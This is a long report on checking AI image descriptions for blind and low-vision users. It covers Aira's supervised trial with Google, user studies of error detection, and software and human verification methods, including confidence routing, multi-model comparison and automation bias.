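Google and Aira announced their trial of a live AI interpreter in May 2025. Danielsen (2025), in *Google and Aira Launch AI Visual Interpreter Pilot Project*, reported that testers had to be in the United States, outside Illinois and Texas, and had to sign a non-disclosure agreement and share data from their sessions. Aira's *Project Astra Trusted Tester Terms of Service* excluded outdoor navigation, remote control of the user's computer and anything involving sensitive information, such as bank details.

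A tester pressed a new button in the Aira app, and an AI voice asked what they wanted to do. The phone streamed live video while the tester talked with the AI as they would with a person on a call. Otillio explained in the National Federation of the Blind podcast that one interpreter silently watched and listened to each session. Interpreters gave feedback on the AI's weaknesses so that the developers could improve it, and they took over if the tester needed help.

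Otillio said interpreters could take over if the AI was hallucinating in a way that seemed to be a problem, if there was a safety concern, or if the tester was getting frustrated. Testers could also ask for a person at any time. According to Aira's *Introducing Project Astra*, the AI session ended once an interpreter stepped in, and the tester had to start a new one to go back to the AI.

This supervision gave less assurance about each answer than a check by Aira Verify. When an interpreter said nothing, the tester couldn't tell whether the interpreter had confirmed the answer, judged a mistake too small to interrupt for, or missed one. The AI's speech also reached the tester and the interpreter at about the same time, so even an alert interpreter could correct a mistake only after the tester had heard it. That delay matters little if the AI misidentifies a shirt, but more if the tester is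 already reaching for a pan that the AI has wrongly called cold.

The interpreter's presence meant the testers could try harder tasks. Mosen objected that a company could be patronising in deciding what was too dangerous for blind people, who have their own hearing, canes and skills. He pointed out that the ban on outdoor navigation might stop somebody from using the AI to browse a farmers' market outdoors but allow it if rain moved the stalls inside. Otillio agreed that the market was a reasonable use. He said that with an interpreter on every call, the trial could explore such limits case by case, though crossing a street still called for caution.

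It is less clear how long the constant supervision lasted. In the same set of answers, Aira stated that interpreters were monitoring every call and promised supervision for "sessions that are eligible". By February 2026, a copy of Aira's page about the trial on another site carried the heading "Human verification, when you want it" and described an interpreter as available to verify or take over when the AI reached its limits. This suggests a move from watching every session towards helping on request, but the page does not state that monitoring had stopped.

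In Double Tap's undated report *AI with a Human Touch*, online in June 2026, Alicia Omoigui, Aira's head of service delivery, called the interpreters a "safety net" who could take over a call at any time. Her description would fit either arrangement.

Aira's engineers also examined testers' reports between sessions and passed problems on to Google, and its specialists helped set and assess the safety limits of what became Guided Vision, according to SMARTmania's *Gemini a asistované vidění*. This work may have reduced mistakes in the public product, but it can't catch new ones while someone is using the product.

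If the trial went safely, the interpreters listening in may deserve some of the credit. Guided Vision apparently has no interpreter listening, so its users would need to know how often the trial's interpreters stepped in, and why. Neither Aira nor Google has published a count.

### The five arrangements compared

| Arrangement | What triggers it | What the person sees | Whether the user learns that a check took place |
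|---|---|---|---|
| On-request verification (Aira Verify) | The user presses a button | The photos, the user's messages and the AI's answers | Yes, the user gets a confirmation or a revised description |
| Handover (Be My Eyes) | The user calls a volunteer | The live camera view, but not necessarily the AI's answer | The user knows that a person answered, but the AI's answer may remain unchecked |
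| Review before publication | The publisher's or disability office's own routine | The image, the draft alt text and usually the surrounding page | Usually not |
| Interpreter consulting an AI | The interpreter gets an unfamiliar question during a call | The live camera view and the AI's answer | Unclear, since Aira has not said whether interpreters tell callers |
| Supervision of a live AI (Aira and Google DeepMind's trial, as described in 2025) | The start of an AI session | The live video and the conversation | Testers know that somebody is watching, but learn of a mistake only if the interpreter steps in |

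## When the user decides what to check

With both Aira Verify and calls to Be My Eyes volunteers, the user, who can't see the image, decides which AI descriptions a human checker reviews. An interpreter might correct every wrong description she receives, but users have little reason to send her one they believe.

In an experiment, 12 blind and low-vision participants noticed about half of an app's mistakes. They were almost as confident in the mistakes they accepted as in the correct answers.

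### How many mistakes users notice

In *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, Hong and Kacorri (2024) delivered 15 groceries and a phone to each participant's home and followed along by video call. Several products felt much the same in the hand, such as Coca-Cola and Diet Coke, or apricot and mango sparkling water. The phone ran URCam, an object-recognition app that the researchers had trained on blind people's photos of the same products. It labeled each photo with a short description, or with "Don't know" when its confidence was low.

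Participants picked up an item and photographed it until the app produced a label. They then said whether the label was right and how certain they were. Everyone went through the items twice, for 30 labels per person. On average, 76% of the labels were correct.

| The app's label | The participant's judgement | Average number per person | Share of these judgements that were certain or very certain |
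|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 21.83 | 90% |
| Wrong | Correct | 3.67 | 84% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3.17 | 76% |
| Correct | Wrong | 0.83 | 40% |

The average participant caught 49% of the errors they met. The standard deviation was 32 percentage points, so some people caught most of theirs and others caught few. (The two rows of wrong labels add up to slightly less than the 7.33 per person that Hong and Kacorri report, and they don't explain the gap.)

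If these participants had pressed a verify button whenever they judged a label wrong, each would have sent a checker four labels, about three of them actually wrong. Checking those labels would have been worthwhile, but the checker would never have seen the other three or four errors. Sending every label they felt unsure about as well would have helped only a little. According to the table, this would have added nearly three labels per person, about two of them correct, and still left three errors unsent.

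Practice made participants faster but no better at catching errors. Their average time to judge a label fell from 6.8 seconds in the first round to 4.2 seconds in the second. They caught 51% of the errors in the first round and 46% in the second, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They took 3.9 seconds when they felt very certain and about 8 seconds at every lower level of certainty.

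Eight of the 12 participants disagreed that errors were hard to identify. But people can judge this only from the errors they notice, and those were often the easy ones to catch. One man knew a label was wrong because diced tomatoes and chicken broth move differently inside their containers. A woman discovered that the app had mislabelled one of her two cans of sparkling water only when it called the second one apricot too.

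The experiment was easier than everyday life in some ways, because the researchers had told participants which 15 products to expect and asked them about every label. At home, nobody prompts a person to question a label. But the groceries were not the participants' own, which made the task harder because they couldn't reject a label like "Diet Coke" by reasoning that they never buy it. Four participants were legally blind with some useful sight, and at least one of them used it to judge the labels.

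URCam also gave only a product name, while a VLM produces whole sentences. A longer description gives the user more chances to spot a contradiction, but Hong and Kacorri expect longer descriptions to make errors harder to detect. They did not test this.

### How often users ask a sighted person

In March 2025, Garg and colleagues surveyed 86 BLV people, all of whom used a screen reader and regularly used at least one AI tool to describe images. More than half said that they "rarely" or less often checked an AI's product descriptions with a sighted person. They knew where to find sighted help, since half of the respondents used a service such as Aira or Be My Eyes to identify products at least once a week.

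Checking rarely can be reasonable. GPT-4.1 got only 1.5% of clear product photos wrong, so a user with photos that good would have to send about 66 descriptions, on average, to find one error. But the few descriptions that users send need to include the wrong ones, especially the dangerous ones.

The survey gives some idea of how people choose. It asked whether they would turn to AI or to human help for various tasks.

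| Task | Respondents who would mostly or almost always use only AI (out of 86) |
|---|---|
| Reading a food label | 59 |
| Identifying toiletries or other personal care products | 58 |
| Identifying an unknown item at home | 55 |
| Reading a medication label | 39 |
| Checking for allergens | 32 |
| Comparing two products | 27 |
| Checking an expiry date | 23 |

Respondents were more cautious about allergens than about food labels in general. When safety mattered most, 46 of them leaned towards human help. Medication labels did not fit this pattern well. A wrong dose can do more harm than expired food, yet 39 people would rely mainly on AI for medicines and only 23 for expiry dates.

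Expiry dates are often small and hard to find, and people may have learned from experience that AI struggles with them. Medicines are also private, and 48 respondents said they would mostly use AI alone when personal privacy mattered most. The survey did not establish which of these explains the difference. It also recorded what people said they would do, which may differ from what they actually do. Somebody who lets an AI read a medicine bottle may already know the bottle by its shape.

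Some respondents had caught an AI misreading a medicine. One heard the name of a drug they knew they had never had. Another took a medicine wrongly for some time before noticing that the prescription was lasting far too long and calling the pharmacy to check. After such experiences, some people stopped using AI for medicines and turned to sighted helpers or to ScripTalk, which reads the label's details from a radio tag instead of a photo.

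Hong and Kacorri found a similar reluctance to check when they interviewed their 12 participants about the camera apps they used regularly. The participants described 20 cases, each one person's use of one app, and a few of these involved human services such as Aira. In nine of the 20 cases, the person never verified the results. "If it says it's a $5 bill, I believe it," said one man about Seeing AI. Another knew that the app sometimes got the name of a canned soup wrong, but didn't consider that "wrong enough to call it wrong".

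### What users can find out for themselves

Blind users can test a description in many ways without another person's help. These checks can settle a question immediately or give the user a reason to send the description to a person. Each catches only some kinds of error.

Touch and sound are the quickest ways to check. For *Misfitting With AI*, Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 blind people about how they verify what AI tells them. One had heard that a package might be an ice pop or an ice cream bar, but could feel through the wrapping that it was corn on the cob. Another could more or less tell cans of beans, corn and tomatoes apart by shaking them. A third rejected an app's answer of "light blue" because the fabric felt like that of a lavender shirt.

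These checks can reveal that the AI named the wrong object, and sometimes the wrong variety if the user knows the item well. They can't reveal a wrong dose, date or price, because the user can't feel print. They also don't work for anything out of reach, such as a sign across the street. Smell can distinguish dill from oregano, which were both among the groceries in Hong and Kacorri's study, but often only after the user has opened the jar.

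Some people test a description by acting on it. One participant in Alharbi and colleagues' interviews asked Be My AI for the extension number printed on their office phone, then dialled it to see whether the phone would ring. The call went to the school counsellor instead. This test works very well when a mistake is obvious at once and harmless, as with a wrong number. It is less suitable for checking a medication dose, because a mistake may cause harm before the person notices it, or may never be noticed.

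Taking another photo can expose errors caused by blur, glare or bad framing, unless the second photo has the same fault. Users often can't tell whether it does. Only six of Garg and colleagues' respondents felt very or extremely confident that they would know why a photo was not good enough. Hong and Kacorri's participants took new photos when the app answered "Don't know", most often after turning the item round. They did so because that answer alerted them to a problem, which a confident wrong label would not do.

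A new photo may also produce a different answer, in which case the user knows that at least one answer is wrong but not which one. One participant in the experiment became unsure of the app altogether when it gave her different information the second time. A sighted person could settle such a disagreement immediately, so conflicting answers are among the best reasons to press a verify button.

Users also check an answer by asking the AI the same question again. Adnin and Das (2024), in *I look at it as the king of knowledge*, interviewed 19 blind users of AI tools, some of whom repeated a question later or in a new chat to see whether the answer changed. If several answers were about equally likely, the model may well give a different one the second time, which shows that the first was a guess. But if something in the photo makes one wrong answer far more likely than the rest, the model will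 tend to repeat it. Be My AI called one user's white cane a hiking pole, and continued to do so after the user asked which of the two it was.

Adnin and Das themselves saw Be My AI consistently misdescribe a sample photo of a man with a dog, putting his cane and the dog's leash in the wrong hands. One participant, Sara, wondered whether the upload had flipped the picture, but it had not. When a description turned out to be wrong, all of the participants first suspected the photo, and some readily blamed their own photography. A user who thinks this way will take another photo, but that won't correct a mistake the model makes even when the photo is good.

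Asking the AI for its reasons can reveal more than asking for the answer again. When Be My AI described an animal as a guide dog, a participant called Ethan told it to prove this. It replied that it had assumed so because of the white cane, which showed that the description had presented an inference as something visible. Asking for reasons helps only if the user questions the right detail, and the explanation can also be wrong because the model generates it in the same way as the description.

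A second app provides a more independent check. One person photographed a room and got a clock from one app and a hat from another, which showed that neither could be trusted. The three models that misidentified the blurred can of kidney beans each named a different food, so a user who compared any two of the four answers would have noticed a conflict. But three of the models identified a pack of Sprite Zero as Pepsi. Agreement between two apps is even weaker evidence when both use the same underlying model, and the apps' names don't reveal whether they do.

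Sometimes a second app can't help. One user knew that Be My AI had listed the buttons on a grill in the wrong order, but Seeing AI was of no use because the buttons had symbols and that app was better at reading text.

These checks take effort, so people usually begin by judging whether an answer sounds right. Adnin and Das found that their participants often skipped verification when a response didn't "seem fishy". Three of them doubted that the dog in the sample photo was a Rottweiler, since that breed seldom guides blind people. People who know a place or subject well can catch many errors this way. One regular at a bar noticed that Be My AI had listed brands the bar didn't sell.

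Users who check a description only when it seems wrong miss errors that sound plausible. One user's app gave the deadline for some paperwork as 1 October instead of 10 January because it read "10/01" in the wrong order. Either date would have sounded reasonable. Users also sometimes doubt descriptions that are correct. A teacher doubted that a school staff room contained a vending machine, asked a colleague, and learned that it did.

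Adnin and Das name three considerations besides believability: what the information is for, how much depends on it, and how easily the user can verify it. These can conflict, as when a user suspects a description is wrong but doesn't check it because no sighted person is around. Detail also makes a VLM's answers more believable than the short labels of older apps. Even participants who were sceptical of AI in general tended to trust Be My AI, partly because its descriptions seemed detailed enough and partly because they valued not having to ask anyone.

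### The case for trusting users' judgement

Researchers worried about misplaced trust well before VLMs. MacLeod and colleagues (2017) studied how blind people responded to automatic captions on social media photos. According to Hong and Kacorri's summary, participants tended to trust the captions even when the captions were wrong and made no sense.

Tang, Abdolrahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Everyday Uncertainty*, think distrust is more common now that people know more about AI's limits. In 2024 they interviewed 20 blind screen reader users, who expected errors and treated every description as provisional. One man used AI to choose photos to post online. He didn't mind if it confused one kind of palm tree with another, as long as it could tell scenery from people. Another said he never used these tools for anything important. A third was about to microwave what Seeing AI had called a hot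 pie when he realised the package was macaroni cheese.

Other interviews support this account. Adnin and Das's participants agreed that it was unsafe to rely entirely on AI for financial or medical decisions, but they accepted more errors in personal matters. One participant, Julia, used Be My AI to write alt text but had a sighted person check it before publication, because other blind people would depend on it. Most of Alharbi and colleagues' participants advised beginners to experiment with the tools, and one warned against testing them where a wrong answer could do harm.

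Habits like these can protect people who can't tell which descriptions are wrong. Someone who never relies on AI to read a dosage doesn't need to notice when it misreads one. To follow such a rule, users only need to know what they are using the description for. If they checked only the descriptions they doubted, they would have to judge images they can't see.

Users can also be sceptical of the people who would do the checking. Many of Tang and colleagues' participants hesitated to call volunteers, whose help varied in quality. After putting time into a conversation with an AI, they didn't want to start again with a stranger. Some had found that sighted people describe whatever catches their eye, in no useful order. One woman instead chose her helpers by subject, asking her mother about colours and her father about cars.

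Trained interpreters also drew criticism. One participant recalled an online post about an Aira interpreter who agreed with an AI that a person's hands were resting on a braille book. Members of the poster's group thought the object looked more like a sheet of candy buttons, which are small dots of candy in rows on paper. The story is second-hand, but it shows why a practised user might treat an interpreter's "OK" as one more opinion. People who seldom ask for verification may have considered how reliable the checkers are, as well as how reliable the AI is.

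Given all this, it is unfair to call blind users naive. But the interviews include only errors someone eventually discovered, so they can't show how many errors sceptical users miss. A user who expects errors in general may still miss a particular one.

A blind researcher on Tang and colleagues' team tested how well Be My AI could describe a radiator's control panel. He switched the buttons on and off and kept rewording his questions to see whether the answers would follow the changes. He realised only when he checked with his partner that the AI had been giving details that didn't match the panel, such as a green power button when the button wasn't lit. He described this as a turning point in how far he trusted the tool. Few people will test an everyday description this thoroughly.

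### A can that nobody would send

One of Garg and colleagues' respondents, whose husband is very allergic to peaches, reported that an AI had described canned pears as canned peaches. This was the safer mistake, since the family is unlikely to serve him anything they believe to be peaches. If the AI had described canned peaches as pears, he might have eaten them.

A blind woman is making dessert for her husband, who has the same allergy. She photographs a can from the cupboard and hears that it contains pear halves in light syrup. She bought pears last week, so she expected this answer. The can is the right size and weight, and when she shakes it, the fruit moves as pears would. Each of these checks, by memory, touch and sound, has made her more confident in the description.

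A sharper photo or another app might give the right answer, but the woman has no reason to try either. If she asks the AI whether it is sure the can contains pears, it may repeat its answer. Once the can is open, the smell could warn her if she thinks to sniff it and recognises peaches through the syrup. An interpreter who could read the word "peaches" in her photo would correct the description in seconds, but she doesn't press the button to request one.

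If she had made a rule beforehand that a person must confirm every can of fruit meant for her husband, the can would get to a checker, because the rule applies however convincing the AI's description sounds. But she would have to follow it even when dinner is late, the answer seems obvious, and the AI has been right about dozens of earlier cans. The rule would also protect her husband only from foods she had thought to include. If it covered canned fruit but not jars of chutney, he could still be served a chutney made with peaches.

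## When software decides what to check

An app could send the description of the can of fruit to an interpreter even though the woman believes the can holds pears. To do this, it needs some sign that a description may be wrong and a routing rule that decides which descriptions go to a checker. Possible signs include a poor photo, low model confidence, a refusal to answer, and conflicting answers from one model or several. These signs can expose errors that a user has no reason to suspect, but they fail when several models give the same wrong answer with high confidence.

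### When a description is worth sending

Asking a person takes time, and the person can be wrong too. A description is worth sending when

P(AI wrong) × cost of error > P(person wrong) × cost of error + cost of waiting

where P stands for probability. Both costs have to be in the same unit, such as the number of minutes a user would give up to avoid the mistake or the wait.

In two invented cases, asking a person to check a description takes two minutes. In the first, a wrong soup flavour would cause the user five minutes of annoyance. The AI is wrong 10% of the time and the person 2%. The average loss is half a minute from trusting the AI and 2.1 minutes from asking, so the app should release the description unchecked. In the second, a wrong medicine dose would do harm equivalent to losing 5,000 minutes. The AI is wrong only 1% of the time and the person 0.5%. The average loss is 50 minutes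 from trusting the AI and 27 from asking, so the app should send the description to a person.

The rule sends a person the description that is more likely to be right, because much more depends on it. Software that sent only the most doubtful descriptions would skip this one and send the other.

The harm an error could cause is the hardest part for software to estimate. A photo of a can doesn't show that someone in the house is allergic to peaches. The user could set a rule that a person must check all canned fruit. But if the app relied on the AI's description to recognise canned fruit, it would miss a can of peaches that the AI had mistaken for sweetcorn.

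Sometimes a new photo is better than either choice. According to *BLaVe-CoT* (2025), crowd workers found about 28% of the questions in VizWiz difficult to answer, and an interpreter working from the same photo may do no better.

### How many descriptions to release

Whatever signal of doubt the software uses, the service still has to choose a cut-off for sending descriptions to a human checker. In this invented example, an AI produces 1,000 descriptions, 100 of them wrong, and the software gives each one a confidence score out of 100.

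| Rule | Released unchecked | Wrong among those released | Sent to a person | Wrong among those sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 0 | 0 |
| Release scores of 60 or more | 800 | 40 (5%) | 200 | 60 |
| Release scores of 90 or more | 500 | 10 (2%) | 500 | 90 |

The first 200 descriptions sent to checkers include 60 errors, or nearly one in three. If the service raises the cut-off to 90, checkers review 300 more descriptions but find only 30 more errors, or one in ten. Raising the cut-off therefore takes more of the checkers' time for each additional error found. Ten wrong descriptions score above 90, and no checker sees them unless the service sends nearly everything.

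### Photo quality

An app can judge a photo's quality before the model describes it. This is a promising signal for deciding what to check, since the models make most of their errors on flawed photos. Garg and colleagues' results show roughly how much it could help. GPT-4.1 misdescribed 295 of their 1,859 product photos, or 16%. If every flawed photo had gone to a person, 284 of those errors would have been sent for review. The other 11 would have been among the 729 descriptions released without review, an error rate of 1.5%.

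However, the checkers would have received 61% of all the photos, and the AI had already described three quarters of those correctly. Sending only photos with more than one flaw would have reduced the checkers' share to 36%, but 90 of the 1,189 descriptions released without a check (7.6%) would have been wrong.

Real software would probably do worse than the crowd workers who labelled these photos, and it would also have to sort the medium-quality photos that the test left out.

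Apps such as Seeing AI and Be My AI already respond to poor photos by asking the user for a better one. That costs less than an interpreter's time and is sometimes the only thing that would help. In a study by Davis and colleagues, cited by Garg and colleagues, only 46% of 265 VizWiz photos of medicine packaging were legible. If the label is still blurred after several tries, a live call makes more sense than another request.

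### Confidence

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Software can pick out the most doubtful tenth of descriptions without calibrated scores, as long as wrong answers tend to score lower than right ones. But it needs calibrated probabilities to weigh the risk of an error against the wait for a human check. If the model in the medicine example put its chance of error at 0.1% instead of the true 1%, the person would seem less reliable than the model, and the app would release the dose unchecked.

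Software can get a confidence figure by asking the model for one. The model generates "90% sure" the same way it generates the rest of its answer, so the number may not reflect how often such answers are right. Software can also compute a figure from the probabilities the model assigned to each word, but these partly measure phrasing. The model may assign a very high probability to "the" and a much lower one to the number that follows, and only the number matters to the user.

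Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, point out two more problems. (An MLLM, or multimodal large language model, is much the same as a VLM here.) Companies with closed models often don't provide confidence scores, so apps built on those models may have none to use. A single score also can't describe a whole paragraph. "A bar chart" may be certain while "the highest price is $284,359" is a guess, so a useful system would have to score each claim separately.

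Withholding low-confidence answers also leaves many errors. The app in Hong and Kacorri's grocery experiment replaced its least confident labels with "Don't know", yet about a quarter of the remaining labels were wrong.

An app could read the scores to users instead of acting on them. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) develops quality scores for the explanations that VLMs give with their answers, and warns that users might rely too heavily on the scores. Automatic routing carries a similar risk, because users who know that the app sends doubtful descriptions to a person may take the lack of human review as a sign that a description is accurate.

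### Declining to answer

Abstention, where a model declines to answer because the image doesn't support an answer, would be the simplest signal, but models often answer when they should decline. When a model does decline, the software only has to detect the refusal and offer the user the chance to take another photo or ask a person.

For *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (2025), Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues at the University of Copenhagen and Heriot-Watt University surveyed 106 participants to find out what visually impaired people needed from these models. Respondents' concerns included complex scenes and cultural context. The researchers used the answers to build five tests: describing culturally specific images, answering questions in several languages, reading braille from a photo, recognising assistive devices and answering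 questions about videos.

The tests covered twelve openly available models with up to 11 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it* (Hildebrandt, 2026) reports that most of the models struggled with braille and recognised everyday objects more readily than the equipment many blind people depend on. Some replied in English to questions in other languages.

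The video test included 294 questions that the clip did not contain enough information to answer. Of the seven models tested on these, the best handled 17.7% correctly and the worst 7.7%. When the researchers instructed the models to reply "Not enough information" to such questions, most still got no more than half of the questions right, and two began to decline too often.

The models were small and date from 2025 or earlier, and the questions were about video, so these percentages can't be applied to a current commercial app reading a label. They do show how much abstention depends on the instructions. A developer can get more refusals by asking for them, but some of the extra refusals will be for questions the model could have answered, and each of those makes the user wait.

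Anders Søgaard, one of the researchers, told Hildebrandt that "the most difficult questions receive the most confident answers". The article includes no measurements of confidence to support this. If he is right, a system that triggers a human check only when an answer shows signs of doubt would be least likely to trigger one for the hardest questions, where checks are most needed.

Even when a model is right not to answer, the user doesn't always need a human checker. If the back of a packet never came into view, the app would help more by prompting the user to turn the packet round. The software therefore needs the reason for a refusal as well as the refusal itself.

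### Asking the same question several times

Software can repeat a question and compare the answers, as some users already do by hand. One blind participant in *Say It My Way* (2026) would ask about a colour "a couple of times to make sure", and others compared answers from different apps when accuracy mattered. The paper suggests that apps could run extra checks in the background or present alternative answers. Background checks would cover text, which participants verified less often than descriptions.

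Five undergraduates at the University of Maryland built a prototype of this kind, VerifAI, in ten weeks in the summer of 2025. A user uploads a photo and asks a question. The app then asks OpenAI's GPT-4o the same question many times and measures how similar the answers are (University of Maryland, *TRAILS Summer Fellows Develop Technology to Enhance Reliability in AI Responses*, 2025). If they are similar enough, the user hears them. Otherwise, the app suggests taking another photo or asking a human.

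The university's account gives no accuracy figures, so it is unclear how many errors VerifAI detects or how often it interrupts users over correct answers. Both depend heavily on how it measures similarity. A crude measure would treat "heat for four minutes" and "heat for five minutes" as nearly identical because they differ by only one word. It could also treat "a tin of soup" and "Campbell's chicken chowder" as a disagreement because they have no words in common, even though both may be correct.

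Changing the wording of the question produces more variation, though some of it is harmless. Chen and colleagues asked Gemini whether some clothes matched, and it said they didn't really. When they asked whether the clothes went well with each other, it called them "a fairly standard casual combination". If the software sent that disagreement to an interpreter, the user would get a third opinion on a matter of taste.

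Repetition exposes guesses that vary, but a model that consistently calls a white cane a hiking pole will pass the test every time.

VerifAI recommends human help, but the user has to arrange it. Users also have to start Aira Verify requests and calls to Be My Eyes volunteers themselves. Cloudsight's patent describes something closer to fully automatic routing, but it doesn't show that blind people's photos go through such a system today.

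### Letting users hear the differences

Chen and colleagues presented the disagreements to the users themselves. They recruited 15 blind and low-vision people who already used AI descriptions and chose nine difficult images, six from VizWiz and three from Reddit. The images included a washing machine's control panel, a medicine bottle and an outfit. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each described every image three times.

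Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then split the nine descriptions into individual facts and combined them. In one example from the paper, the combined text describes a coffee table with a marble, glass or wooden top and gives the number of descriptions that support each version. A shorter summary lists the models' agreements and disagreements, and the details that only one model mentioned.

Each participant heard a single description for three of the images, a list of all nine descriptions for another three, and the combined text and summary for the rest. They had up to four minutes per image to point out claims that seemed unreliable, then rated the description's reliability.

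| What participants heard | Claims flagged per image | Wrong or speculative claims correctly flagged, in total | False alarms, in total | Average reliability rating (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One description | 0.53 | 18 | 5 | 5.78 |
| List of nine descriptions | 2.24 | 69 | 17 | 4.76 |
| Combined text and summary | 2.62 | 91 | 13 | 3.93 |

Participants flagged almost five times as many claims with the combined version as with a single description. Some of that increase is unsurprising, because nine descriptions contain more wrong claims than one does. The counts also don't show what share of the errors participants caught. Comparing the combined version with the list is fairer, since both came from the same nine descriptions. Participants correctly flagged more claims and raised fewer false alarms with the combined version than with the list.

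Without other versions of a description to compare, people had little basis for judging its reliability. One participant found a description of a chart about Taylor Swift's lyrics very reliable because it never said "perhaps" or "there may be", but the chart was among the images that led to the most factual errors. When participants had several versions, they based well over 90% of their flags on inconsistencies.

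This habit also caused false alarms. One image was a map covered in numbers, and each model picked out different ones. A participant flagged the correct figure for Romania because only some descriptions included it. If software sent every such claim to a checker, the checker would spend much of their time on details that one model had mentioned and another had left out.

The lower reliability ratings are appropriate for these images, which the researchers chose because models tend to disagree about them. Before the experiment, participants had rated AI descriptions in general at 4.56 out of 7. They trusted a single fluent description of a difficult image more than that, and the combined version less. It is unknown whether the combined version would also make people doubt accurate descriptions of easy photos.

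Chen and colleagues did not measure how much listening time the extra material added. As a rough guide, GPT-4V's answers in Huh and colleagues' study averaged 73 words, and nine answers of that length would take more than three minutes to hear at 200 words a minute, though many screen-reader users listen faster. Thirteen of the 15 participants said the list contained too much to process, and several struggled to remember earlier versions while listening to later ones. Eleven liked the short summary best.

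People don't always welcome tools that make them more careful. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which crowd workers gave the lowest ratings to the designs that most reduced their reliance on AI. In Chen and colleagues' study, however, 14 of 15 participants preferred hearing variations to a single description. When they could try the system on their own images, most chose ones where a mistake could matter, such as a medicine dosage and a tornado's predicted path.

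A user who opens a comparison tool only for important images would probably not open it for a can of pears. Software could run the comparison on every photo and alert the user only when the answers conflict on something the user asked about. It could then send only the disputed claim to an interpreter, who would have far less to check than a whole description.

### When models make the same mistake

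Comparing models' descriptions reveals errors when the models fail in different ways. One of Garg and colleagues' photos showed a rotated coffee-machine pod of Bigelow lemon herb tea. Gemini identified it, but GPT-4.1 described a cap from a bottle of iced tea and Molmo described a box of butter, so comparing their answers would reveal a problem.

The models agreed on wrong answers for other photos. All four mistook a can of Manwich, a sloppy joe sauce, for plain tomato sauce. The label showed part of the logo and a picture of the finished sandwich, but the tomatoes were easier to see. Software that released descriptions whenever the models agreed would have released this one at its highest confidence level.

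A majority vote can discard the right answer. GPT-4.1 correctly identified a box of Select Choice granola bars. Gemini and Molmo both called the brand Quaker, although Gemini had transcribed the words "SELECT CHOICE" from the box. Llama mistook the word "Chewy" for the brand name. Quaker would have won with two of the four votes.

Models share mistakes partly because they learn from similar material. Companies train them on large collections of images and text, much of it from the web, where well-known brands appear far more often than a shop's own label. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the term "prior bias" for plausible answers that follow such statistical patterns rather than the image. If two models have both learned that chewy granola bars are usually Quaker's, a matching answer from the second adds little evidence that the first is right. The overlap in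 training data is sometimes known. Three of the twelve models that Karamolegkou and colleagues tested had been trained on VizWiz, and the developers of three others had not disclosed their training data.

The models also receive the same photo. GPT-4.1 made errors on 295 of Garg and colleagues' photos, and Gemini on 351. If these errors were unrelated, both models would be wrong on roughly 56 photos. But both fail far more often on flawed photos, which alone raises the expected number to about 81. Similar training would raise it further.

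These are estimates from the published accuracy figures, which don't include the number of photos both models got wrong. Garg and colleagues released their dataset, so it should be possible to count those photos. The count would need to separate photos where both models gave the same wrong answer from photos where their wrong answers differed, because software can detect a disagreement even when both models are wrong.

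A service could estimate how often its models agree on a wrong description by sending interpreters a random sample of the descriptions on which the models agreed. If it sampled one in fifty, the other forty-nine would still reach users unchecked.

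## What human checkers catch, miss and add

An interpreter checking an AI description reads it, compares each claim with the image, and then approves or rewrites the text. She can make a mistake at any step. When researchers gave people an AI draft, many accepted it with little change, and crowd workers who corrected captions mostly replaced words and seldom added missing details. The detection rate, the share of wrong descriptions that checkers recognise as wrong, is unknown for blind people's photos. None of these studies measured it, and Aira has not published a figure for its interpreters.

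Suppose a man photographs a box of ibuprofen and asks how many tablets he can take at once. The AI answers that the tablets are 200 mg and he can take one or two. The dose printed on the box is one 400 mg tablet at a time, and the box also has an asthma warning that the AI leaves out. The man asks for a check, and an interpreter opens his request.

### Reading the AI's answer

The interpreter reads the AI's answer, "200 mg", before she looks at the box. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it, could then lead her to glance at the photo, recognise the brand, see a number ending in two zeros and approve the answer.

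*How University Disability Services Professionals Write Image Descriptions for HCI Figures* (Raees, Iwamoto and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest recent experiment. The researchers recruited 12 people from university disability offices, which write alt text for students, often on subjects their staff have never studied. Each participant tried to write alt text for four figures from one human-computer interaction (HCI) paper unaided, then for four from another with ChatGPT-4o.

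About 65% of the participants' exchanges with ChatGPT asked it to write the alt text. Another 27% asked it to analyse the paper or a figure, and fewer than 10% asked it to improve its text. Participants also made changes by hand that aren't in the chat logs, and about half turned bullet points into paragraphs. They did not ask ChatGPT to check its descriptions against the paper, and those who knew least about HCI tended to accept its text without analysing it. One participant thought it had described some images so well that "I did not feel like adding my own stuff."

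Raees and colleagues then asked 11 people with HCI expertise to rate 24 of the finished texts, two for each of 12 figures.

| Average rating (higher is better) | Staff alone | Staff with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 3.73 | 4.27 |
| Completeness | 3.80 | 4.41 |
| Clarity | 3.60 | 4.24 |
| Effectiveness | 3.17 | 4.15 |
| Descriptiveness | 3.16 | 4.15 |

The texts written with ChatGPT scored higher on every measure, including accuracy. But the experts rated no texts by ChatGPT alone, so the scores don't show whether the staff improved its drafts, made them worse or barely affected them. The researchers had also picked the most consistent texts for the experts to rate, which probably raised the scores for both methods.

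At least one error survived human checking, in the description of a figure that showed three classroom layouts with dots marking where some devices stood. The AI-assisted text described all the dots in one layout as being at the centre of the table groups, but some were at the far end. An expert noticed this and thought it looked like an AI's mistake. A staff member with no knowledge of human-computer interaction could have found it by looking at the dots.

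The staff's confidence was a poor guide to quality. They felt more confident in the texts they had written with ChatGPT, but their confidence in those texts barely correlated with the experts' ratings (0.11). For the texts they had written alone, the correlation was negative (−0.33).

Automation bias is probably weaker when people check labels than it was among the staff. The staff were using ChatGPT to get through a difficult writing task, whereas an interpreter checking a box of tablets has to decide whether an answer is right, which should make her more critical. She also needs no special knowledge to compare one number with another. But the bias may be just as strong when an editor who knows no chemistry reviews the description of a molecule.

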